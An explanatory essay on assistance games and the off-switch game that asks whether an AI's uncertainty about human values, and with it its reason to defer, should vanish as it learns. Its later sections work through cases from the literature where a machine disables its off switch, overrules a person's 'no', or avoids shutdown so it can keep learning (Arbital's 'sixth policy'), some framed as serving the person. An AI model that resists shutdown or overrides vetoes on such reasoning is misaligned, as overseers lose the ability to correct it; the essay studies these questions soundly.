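# Should an assistant's uncertainty about human values disappear as it learns?

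## Assistance games and two meanings of moral uncertainty

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing, at the start, what the person wants. The machine assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about the person's preferences and revises those probabilities as it watches the person act. Researchers developed the model for safety reasons, because a capable machine with a fixed objective will tend to resist interference, and people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly. A machine unsure of the objective has some reason to ask and to wait. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that it also has some reason to leave its off switch working for a person who chooses well. But these reasons weaken as the machine learns and becomes surer of the objective.

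How much an assistant's uncertainty should shrink as it learns depends on what it is uncertain about. Computer scientists and moral philosophers often mean different things by "moral uncertainty".

### Learning a reward function from choices

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Economists and philosophers usually call this a "utility function". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that gave assistance games their standard definition, uses the example of a person who wants office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.75, a paperclip is worth three times as much as a staple.

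Suppose that the machine considers only two hypotheses, θ = 0.75 and θ = 0.25, and starts with a probability of one half for each. The person has time to make two items, and makes two paperclips. How much this should move the machine depends on how reliably people do what is best by their own lights. A common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. If r is a reward function and c is the option the person chose, then the probability of that choice is

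P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had, and β measures how reliable the person is. Bayes' theorem then gives the new probability of each reward function, the posterior:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / P(c).

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) combines these two steps into one general formula for learning rewards from human choices. With β = 1, the numbers for the office supplies are as follows.

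| The person makes | Reward if θ = 0.75 | Probability if θ = 0.75 | Reward if θ = 0.25 | Probability if θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.5 | 0.507 | 0.5 | 0.186 |
| One of each | 1.0 | 0.307 | 1.0 | 0.307 |
| Two staples | 0.5 | 0.186 | 1.5 | 0.507 |

Someone who prefers paperclips is much more likely to make two of them, so the probability of θ = 0.75 rises from 0.5 to 0.507 / (0.507 + 0.186), or about 0.73. If the person makes the same choice again, it rises to 0.88. If the person had made one of each instead, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, because that choice is equally likely under both hypotheses.

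The machine compares the expected reward of each option, which is the option's average reward across the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the machine can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, θ averages 0.5, so 90 paperclips have an expected reward of 45 and the mixed batch has 50. After the machine observes the person's choice once, the average is about 0.62, and 90 paperclips have the higher expected reward, at about 55.

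The result depends heavily on the assumed model of human choice. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that researchers can substitute a different model and keep the rest of the calculation. If they assume that the person never errs, a single choice of two paperclips reduces the probability of θ = 0.25 to zero. A machine can therefore become certain either because the evidence is good or because its designers overestimated human reliability.

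### The game and Russell's three principles

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older field of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it unchanged. First, a machine that copies a person's reward function may try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, the older methods treat the person as acting alone, but a person who knows that a machine is watching may do better to teach it.

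Their game fixes both. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the world, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function that depends on the parameter, a probability distribution over starting states and parameters, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Chance determines the starting state and the parameter θ. Both players know the odds, but only the person sees θ. In each round, the players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. Both then receive the person's reward, so neither gains by misleading the other.

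The office supplies example shows why a person can benefit from teaching the machine. A person with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them for a reward of 1.04, rather than one of each for 1.00. Suppose a machine is watching that began with every value of θ equally likely and assumes people act as if alone. From the two paperclips it infers that θ is above 0.5, takes the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the person, while the mixed batch would have been worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine makes the mixed batch, so the person loses 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

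Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the two players can play optimally using only the current state of the world and the machine's posterior over θ. The machine needs no other record of the person, because that probability distribution contains everything it has learned from past behaviour and all its remaining doubt.

Later papers have extended the framework. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems. It reports that most early examples had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while it works with about 10^400. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the original arrangement, in which the person knows the objective and the machine does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's hidden state change from round to round, whereas the 2016 definition holds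 θ fixed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the 2016 definition, summarises the idea behind these games in three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats the second principle as the most important for safety, because a machine that takes its objective as given gains nothing from further information about what people want.

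An earlier version of the principles, in *Scientific American*, used "human values" where Russell now writes "preferences". The change matters because a person can prefer something and still doubt whether it is right. The first principle is also not morally neutral. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, adopt all three principles for their mathematics, but add in a footnote that the focus on maximising human utilities is one moral perspective, which they do not necessarily endorse.

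### Two things called moral uncertainty

In writing on AI, "moral uncertainty" often refers to the machine's position in an assistance game. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* defines it as having an uncertain utility function, one that takes different values in different possible worlds. His example is an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he did not. This agent has a motive to study political history. The example is deliberately silly, and it shows that "moral" need not mean much here, since any fact can determine which utility function is correct if the designer has linked the two.

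Philosophers start from a different sort of case. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

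The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* includes a case of Frank Jackson's in which a doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Like Alice, she is unsure what to do, but a laboratory test could resolve her uncertainty. Alice's uncertainty, by contrast, is fundamental, meaning that it remains even when all the relevant non-moral facts are known.

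The two kinds of uncertainty look alike mathematically. MacAskill and colleagues describe a morally uncertain person as having some credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several moral theories. Many of these theories score each option by the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Where the scores can be compared across theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected score. This is the same calculation the machine did with the paperclips, with theories in place of reward functions.

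However, the machine's hypotheses are about a person, whose actions are evidence for or against them, while Alice's are about what she owes to strangers. Suppose that a machine watched Alice for years and could predict with near certainty how she would spend any £20 she was likely to have. Alice could agree with every prediction without learning whether she ought to buy the nets.

A defender of the game might answer that Alice's preferences include a wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, so her moral doubt is already part of θ. This seems true of many people. But to satisfy that wish, the machine would need its own view of what is right, and watching Alice is a poor way to get one, because she doesn't know. Russell does mention versions of the game for people who don't know their own preferences, but an undiscovered preference is still a fact about the person who has it.

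### What a moral judgment is

Whether Alice is in doubt about a fact at all is a further matter, and philosophers disagree about it.

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, cognitivists hold that a sentence such as "lying is wrong" can be true or false, and that to accept it is to believe it, much as one believes that grass is green. A cognitivist need not think that any such sentence is true, and some cognitivists, the error theorists, think that all of them are false. A cognitivist can easily describe Alice's doubt by saying that she believes the proposition that she is obliged to give the money away to degree 0.6, for example. It is also not odd on this view that the ordinary facts leave her unsure. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson, 2020)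 compares certainty about the permissibility of euthanasia with certainty about Goldbach's conjecture, a statement about prime numbers that nobody expects to settle by observation either.

Noncognitivists hold that moral sentences do not describe moral facts, and that the state of mind behind them is closer to desire, approval or disapproval than to belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains the contrast as one of "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match a desire. Early noncognitivists described this state of mind as emotion; Allan Gibbard, a leading recent one, has proposed the acceptance of norms and, later, a kind of planning. All of them distinguish expressing an attitude from reporting it. Someone who hisses at a villain expresses dislike without stating that they dislike him. This distinction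 matters for assistance games because noncognitivists deny that "right" simply means "approved of by Alice". If it did, a machine that had learned what Alice approves of would have learned what is right. On their view, a machine's belief that Alice disapproves of lying, even if accurate, is not itself disapproval of lying.

Quasi-realism is a form of noncognitivism that starts from attitudes and tries to show that people are nevertheless entitled to talk as if there were moral truths, which includes calling a moral claim true, arguing from it, and admitting that they might be mistaken. Simon Blackburn coined the name, and Gibbard has accepted it too. Much of this relies on a thin notion of truth, on which calling "lying is wrong" true adds nothing to saying that lying is wrong. In *Expressivism*, van Roojen (2015) describes the aim as a systematic account of moral language that vindicates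 everyday moral practice. That practice includes being more or less sure of moral claims, so a quasi-realist cannot dismiss Alice's doubt as a confusion. MacAskill and colleagues report that leading noncognitivists agree on this.

Noncognitivists cannot simply borrow the cognitivist's description of moral uncertainty, however. A degree of belief is a degree of belief *that* something is so, and noncognitivists have given up the moral facts that such a belief would be about. The thin notion of truth has a counterpart in a thin notion of belief, which lets them call any state of mind a belief if people express it with an ordinary declarative sentence. But this does not explain what makes one such belief more confident than another, or why degrees of confidence should obey the rules of probability. Desires vary in strength, but their strength already seems to mark something else, namely how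 much is at stake. This is the core of a challenge that Michael Smith put to noncognitivists in 2002.

Moral hypotheses are also harder for the machine to update. To update a hypothesis after someone makes a choice, it needs the probability of that choice if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis that Alice prefers the restaurant makes a dinner reservation more probable, but the hypothesis that she ought to buy the nets doesn't make any of her behaviour more probable unless we assume that people's conduct or opinions tend to follow the moral truth. A cognitivist can make this assumption and argue about how far it holds, but a noncognitivist can't, because on that view there is no independent moral truth to follow.

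Suppose the machine has watched Alice long enough to put the probability that she prefers the restaurant at 0.999. Uncertainty about her preferences now gives it almost no reason to wait for her word. But Alice is still wondering whether she should give the money away. Have the data settled that moral question too, and should the machine now stop deferring and book the table?

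## How uncertainty about rewards makes a machine defer

In an assistance game, whether the machine should book Alice's table without asking depends on how much it expects to gain by waiting for her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to isolate that gain, with one proposed action and one opportunity for the person to stop it.

### Three moves and a theorem

The proposed action is worth U to the person, and U is negative if the person would be better off without it. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The machine moves first. It can act without giving the person a say, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The person and the machine receive the same payoff.

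| The machine's move | Payoff if the person would allow the action | Payoff if the person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The switch can stand for any veto. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game models every situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person.

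The machine's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus the expected payoff of the best thing it could do on its own:

Δ = E[value of waiting] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose first that the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action if U is zero or more and stop it otherwise. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. Replacing the negative values with zeros cannot lower the average, so waiting is worth at least E[U]. It is also worth at least 0, because no negative values remain. Δ is therefore never negative, which is the first half of Theorem 1 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. The second half is that if the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, Δ is positive and waiting is its only optimal move.

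The proof also gives the size of the incentive. For a machine that would otherwise have acted, deferring is worth the expected loss that the person's veto prevents, E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0). For a machine that would otherwise have switched itself off, deferring is worth the expected benefit that the person's permission secures, E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0). The incentive, Δ, is the smaller of these two amounts.

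A corollary is that, for a machine certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. Suppose the machine knows that U is 10 and that the person would veto the action by mistake one time in twenty. Waiting is then worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10. If the person never errs, both are worth 10, so the machine neither gains nor loses by waiting.

Stuart Russell illustrates the theorem with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the numbers. A machine is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for the person it assists. By its estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if it couldn't ask, it would book rather than do nothing. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the person says yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise the person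 says no and the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

Now let the range run from −10 to 90, so that the machine is 90% sure that the person would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The machine still asks, as the theorem requires, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5, and learning more about the person could reduce it further.

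### What the person's answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as exactly analogous to an older theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of it in 1967. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence when each is correct relative to its own evidence.

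Good's answer was that a better-informed choice has a higher expected payoff. Suppose that someone must choose among several acts and can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Then

Σ P(Eₖ) · max E[U(act) | Eₖ] ≥ max E[U(act)],

where each maximum runs over the available acts. On the left, the chooser picks the best act for each result. On the right, the chooser has to pick one act to cover all the results. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has looked can still do what they would have done anyway. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the gain is zero only if every result would lead to the same act or if the chooser already knows what the result will be. Frank Ramsey had a version of the theorem in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and Torsell finds another in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

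Skyrms makes the theorem's assumptions explicit. The chooser must maximise expected utility, in a theory that separates acts from the states of the world that the chooser can't control. The observation must be free and must not change what is being observed. Skyrms gives the example of lighting a match to check that it is dry, which breaks this condition. The chooser must also be certain of updating correctly and then acting on the result. A prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them draw the opposite conclusion from whatever they see lacks this certainty. An assistant may not meet all these conditions either. Neth notes that a machine's proposal might itself change what the person wants, and argues that machines which break some of the other conditions may even avoid free information.

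In the off-switch game, the machine observes the person's decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative. All of the gain from deferring comes from this information, and uncertainty alone would not produce it. If a coin replaced the person in the hotel example, the machine would be just as unsure whether the booking is worth −40, 60 or something in between. But letting the coin decide would be worth only 5 on average, half the 10 expected from booking, so the machine would do better to book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that if the chance of a shutdown doesn't depend on U, a shutdown carries no information about U, and waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off.

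They also recall the standard result that an agent with no way to learn more about its reward function can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average and behave exactly as before. Uncertainty about rewards affects what an agent does only if something might reduce that uncertainty. So if the machine assisting Alice is unsure whether she ought to buy the bed nets, its uncertainty gives it a reason to wait for her answer only to the extent that it treats her answer as evidence about what she ought to do.

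For a machine to defer to a person, that person must also be its best source of information about the reward. In the off-switch game, the person is its only source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on how well calibrated a machine's uncertainty is and on where else it can get its information.

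### People who make mistakes

A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to show why a machine must weigh its own uncertainty against the person's reliability.

To study less extreme cases, they apply the Boltzmann model of choice to the person's two options. This noisily rational person makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake, and allows an action worth U with probability

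π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here, unlike in the earlier formula, a larger β means a less reliable person. At β = 10, the person allows an action worth 30 about 95% of the time, but also allows one worth −5 about 38% of the time. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The subtracted term is what being overruled would cost on average if it happened at random. The added term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action. In the toddler's case σ² is small and the response is weak, so Δ is negative and the car drives on.

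Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumptions about the shape of the machine's beliefs and of the person's errors. Any kind of irrationality in this game, they observe, comes down to some probability of choosing the worse of two options. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth

(1 − ε) · G − ε · L,

where G is Pr(U ≥ 0) times the average value of the good outcomes, and L is Pr(U < 0) times the average size of the bad ones. Acting is worth G − L. A machine that would otherwise act therefore does better to wait only if ε is below L / (G + L). Applied to the hotel, this gives very different results for the two ranges.

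| | Value between −40 and 60 | Value between −10 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Booking without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Asking a person who never errs | 18 | 40.5 |
| Asking a person who errs 2% of the time | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| Error rate above which asking is worse | 31% | 1.2% |

A machine with wide uncertainty should defer even to a person who is wrong almost a third of the time, but one that is already 90% confident should not defer to someone who is wrong 2% of the time.

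Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers could avoid this by making the machine less sure than its evidence warrants. In their version of the game, the machine receives a noisy estimate of what each customer wants. Inflating its uncertainty raised Δ but made the machine less useful to customers, who benefited most when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

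### Misleading signals

The 1.2% in the table is Neth's figure, and it supports an objection to the whole approach. If the machine assigns even a small probability to a misleading answer and is confident enough in its plan, it will act without asking. An answer could be misleading because the machine might mishear the person, or because the person might be lying or self-deceived about what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that the person has no incentive to lie in its version of the game, but people can deceive themselves without any incentive.

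Neth argues that this doesn't contradict Good's theorem, even though the machine in the example satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions, because deferring is different from learning. A machine that learns the person's answer can still choose any action afterwards, while a machine that defers must do what the person decides.

The difference shows at an error rate of 2%. Suppose the machine is 90% sure the person would like the hotel, asks, and hears "no". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the person dislikes the hotel rises from 10% to about 84%. But a disliked booking loses only 5 on average, while a welcome one gains 45, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Listening doesn't reduce the value the machine can expect, but deferring would, so it would book the room even though it believed the refusal was probably sincere.

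Neth accepts that this machine is right not to defer if it starts from reasonable probabilities. If the person's answers are unreliable and the machine has good grounds for confidence, overruling the person serves the person's interests. But if designers cannot write down the right reward function, there is little reason to think they can write down the right prior distribution over reward functions. A machine with a strange prior could be just as confident and wrong. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would accept this and slightly doubts that it would understand their answer, it may go ahead without asking.

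Designers could try to build a machine that treats every answer as truthful. Neth doubts this would work, because a machine needs an accurate picture of people to do well at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

The 1.2% is more or less worrying depending on which mistakes people make. In Neth's model, the person is as likely to err about a booking worth 90 as about one worth 1. The noisily rational person of the previous model errs mostly about bookings that hardly matter, and with that person the machine in the same example should keep asking until the error rate reaches about 8%. But mishearing and self-deception may not follow that pattern, and a more confident machine would tolerate fewer errors under either model. Neth's main conclusion still holds. Once signals can mislead, uncertainty no longer guarantees deference, and whether the machine defers depends on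 its prior.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision, but a capable machine will often know things the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that, in optimal play, a machine sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person it assists is perfectly rational.

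Their main example is about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job, written either for the old version (legacy code) or for the new one (modern code), and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

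| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The expected payoff of always waiting is therefore 1. It rises to 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the person follows the same rule. No other pair of strategies does as well. The machine then acts without asking in half of all cases, including one where the code fails and a fully informed person would have stopped it.

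Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person has all of the machine's useful information. If the machine has all of the person's useful information, it never needs to defer. The original game is an example of the first case, because the machine has no information that the person lacks.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the person at first sees only the digit before the point. The machine then does best by deferring whichever code it has, for an expected payoff of 1. If the person sees the full version number, the machine does best by running one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Only one combination of version and code is disastrous in this variant. A person who sees the full version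 number can veto exactly that combination if they also know which code the machine has, and they can infer this because the machine asks about only one type.

Letting the machine send messages does not reliably make it defer more. If it can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, and the payoff in the original file-deletion example rises to 2. But when the set of messages is limited, Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message makes a machine that always deferred hardly ever defer.

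Garber and colleagues argue that these strategies could do harm even though they earn the highest possible shared payoff, because a machine may avoid shutdown to maximise a payoff function that leaves out some of what people care about. Their model also keeps some favourable assumptions: there is a single round, the person is rational, and answering does not reduce the person's payoff. The last assumption is especially fragile, because in the hotel example with values between −10 and 90, asking would be a mistake if the interruption reduced the person's payoff by more than 0.5.

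### Correcting a machine through actions

How a machine interprets people's actions determines whether they can correct it by acting, without answering any question. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, published in July 2026, studies this problem with a person and a machine who build one of two shapes from blocks. Only the person knows which shape they are building. One block already stands on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and then the machine places the last.

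Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the machine interprets each action as if the person were working alone. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for the wide shape but one of two equally good moves for the tall shape, so seeing it doubles the odds of the wide shape. If the machine initially gave the wide shape a probability of 0.25, that probability rises only to 0.4, so the machine places its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the machine would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape. Whenever the starting probability of the wide shape is below one third, nothing the person does in that step can prevent the wrong result. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because even a perfectly rational person working alone could have placed the block at the side for either shape.

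The proposed remedy is for the machine to assume that the person chose the action with the machine's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed a block on top, to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. As the person's assumed rationality increases, the machine's probability for the wide shape approaches 1 from any starting point above zero. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies for the entire game if every goal has actions that signal only that goal and the person loses nothing by using them. In calculations for the block example, even a machine that starts with a probability of only 0.01 for the wide shape becomes nearly certain after one block if it assumes the person is rational enough.

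The result depends on the person choosing actions in order to be understood. If someone who wanted the tall shape put a block at the side without thinking, the machine would become certain of the wrong goal. Earlier researchers raised a similar worry about machines that assume people are teaching them. The paper argues that such a machine responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not they are actually teaching it, and so gives them more control.

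## How learning reduces deference

In the block-building task, a machine that interprets the person's actions well can become almost certain of the goal after a single block. An assistant is supposed to learn quickly, but whatever it learns about the person also weakens its reason to let the person stop it.

### A worked example

Suppose again that a machine is deciding whether to book a hotel. This time its belief about the booking's value, U, is a normal distribution with mean m = 10 and standard deviation s = 40. Before deciding, it can watch how the person reacts to very similar hotels. Each reaction gives it an estimate of U with a random error whose standard deviation is also 40. These numbers are only illustrative.

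If the person never errs, Theorem 1 of the off-switch game makes the incentive to defer equal to the expected loss that a veto prevents. For a normal belief with a positive mean, that is

Δ = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s),

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of x.

If the person errs with probability e, whatever the stakes, the earlier formula from Wängberg and colleagues applies, with L = Δ and G = m + Δ. The margin in favour of deferring falls from Δ to

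Δ(1 − 2e) − e · m.

After n observations, s falls to 40/√(n + 1). The observations would normally change the mean too, but the table keeps it at 10 to show the effect of s alone.

| Observations | s | Probability that the booking is bad | Δ | Margin if the person errs 1% of the time | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | 11.5 | 11.1 | 35% |
| 3 | 20 | 31% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 22% |
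| 15 | 10 | 16% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 7% |
| 63 | 5 | 2% | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.4% |

With a person who errs 1% of the time, the margin turns negative at the 47th observation. The machine is still uncertain then, and even after 63 observations it assigns a probability of about 1 in 44 to the person being better off without the booking. But by its estimate, a bad booking would leave the person only about 1.9 worse off on average, while mistakenly refusing a good one would leave them about 10 worse off.

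Holding the mean at 10 makes the decline look slower than it would usually be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for normal beliefs and find that it shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. In this example, the mean would end up more than 10 away from zero about four times in five. Wängberg and colleagues warn that normal beliefs are typically unrealistic. Their threshold applies to any distribution, so in principle the last column doesn't depend on the belief's shape, but a belief with a long tail of disasters would keep Δ higher for longer.

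Deference also declines when a machine learns from orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who orders one of ten actions in each round and a machine that decides whether to comply. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of its ten features, and only the person knows the weights. The person is more likely to order actions with higher rewards but sometimes makes mistakes. The machine estimates the weights from the orders so far and picks the action with the highest estimated reward.

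This machine obeys almost every order at first. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only if the order is the best available action. By disobeying some orders, it achieves more for the person than a machine that always obeys. This gain is eventually larger when the person is less rational, but it takes longer to appear because the machine learns less from noisier orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal machine obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

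### The sixth policy

In these examples, the machine learns from the person and only later stops deferring. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable machine may resist correction much earlier, because it can plan to learn.

The argument starts with why a machine would defer to people. The machine thinks that exactly one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to ideal under all three. The machine also believes that people tend to pursue whatever the correct function recommends, though perhaps not very skilfully. It comes to favour U₁ and starts optimising it, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It infers that U₁ is wrong, so it now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each.

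Arbital first gives the machine five policies and then adds a sixth. The scores below are illustrative and assume that the machine could achieve 100 if it knew the correct function, and that people could achieve 60 without the machine.

| Policy | Score if U₂ is correct | Score if U₃ is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Continue with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 3. Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
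| 4. Optimise the average of U₂ and U₃ | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5. Shut down and leave matters to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn more, then optimise | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Among the first five, shutting down is best. People are much worse optimisers than the machine, but they pursue the right goal, which gives a better result than a skilful compromise between two goals. There are exceptions. If U₂ values only paperclips and U₃ values only staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score higher than anything people would do. But a realistic machine would have far more than three candidates, and compromises get worse as the number of candidates grows. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that retells the argument for a general audience, suggests that with enough candidates, even a very weak match between people's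 aims and the correct function would make shutdown the best of the five.

The sixth policy beats all the others. The machine had an incentive to shut down because people's behaviour tracks the correct function. But if behaviour tracks that function, the machine can learn it by watching people and then pursue it more skilfully than they would. Arbital adds that uncertainty no observation could reduce would not restore the incentive, because the machine would then optimise the average of the possible functions.

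Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that without them it will never be sure of the colour. It asks them for the colour, they say red, and it no longer needs them. The machine was uncertain only about the colour, not about whether people wanted the paperclips.

### Acting on certainty that has not arrived

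Foresight makes a difference in the hotel example too. Suppose that the machine has observed nothing yet, so that s is 40 and Δ is 11.5. It can compare four plans:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 |
| Ask a person who never errs | 21.45 |
| Ask a person who errs 1% of the time | 21.12 |
| Watch 63 reactions, then decide alone | 21.33 |

The fourth figure is an average over everything the machine might learn. The machine can't predict whether its estimate will rise or fall, but it can plan to book the hotel if the estimate ends up positive and leave it otherwise. If the person errs 1% of the time, this plan beats asking long before the machine has made the observations that would justify its confidence. The figure of 11.5 was so high because asking was compared only with booking at once or doing nothing.

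As in Neth's example, the machine would still use the person's opinion as evidence. It would have a reason to avoid a veto only if the veto would end the matter before the machine had finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this danger in other sources of information.

The strength of this reason depends on how much effort learning takes. In the example, watching beats asking by only 0.21. If the effort of each observation reduced the payoff by even 0.01, no amount of watching would be worth it. But learning may take little effort for a capable machine with years of recorded human behaviour to study.

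Arbital argues that if people can predict that the machine will prefer to act without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent machine can predict this too. Even if it can't tell which utility function it will end up with, it expects to serve that function better if it is still running, and this expectation is enough to affect what it does now. The same reasoning gives it a motive to stop people from changing its learning rule, since a different rule would lead it to a different final function.

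To keep deferring, a machine would have to believe that its own conclusions will be worse than people's even after it has considered all the evidence, including that people are trying to stop it. But ordinary reasoners learn from such evidence and then trust their updated conclusions. Arbital compares this doubt to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, but nobody has shown that they produce a machine that accepts correction.

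### Whether the loss matters

One reply is that losing deference does no harm if the machine's posterior is right, because a person who insists on shutdown is then making a mistake, which the machine prevents. Neth accepts something close to this for a machine with reasonable starting probabilities.

Stuart Russell made a similar argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published in October 2022. Russell objected that the paperclip machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that even if the prior left out the true utility function, people would still do far better than they could without help if it included one close enough to give them 99.9% of what they could have had.

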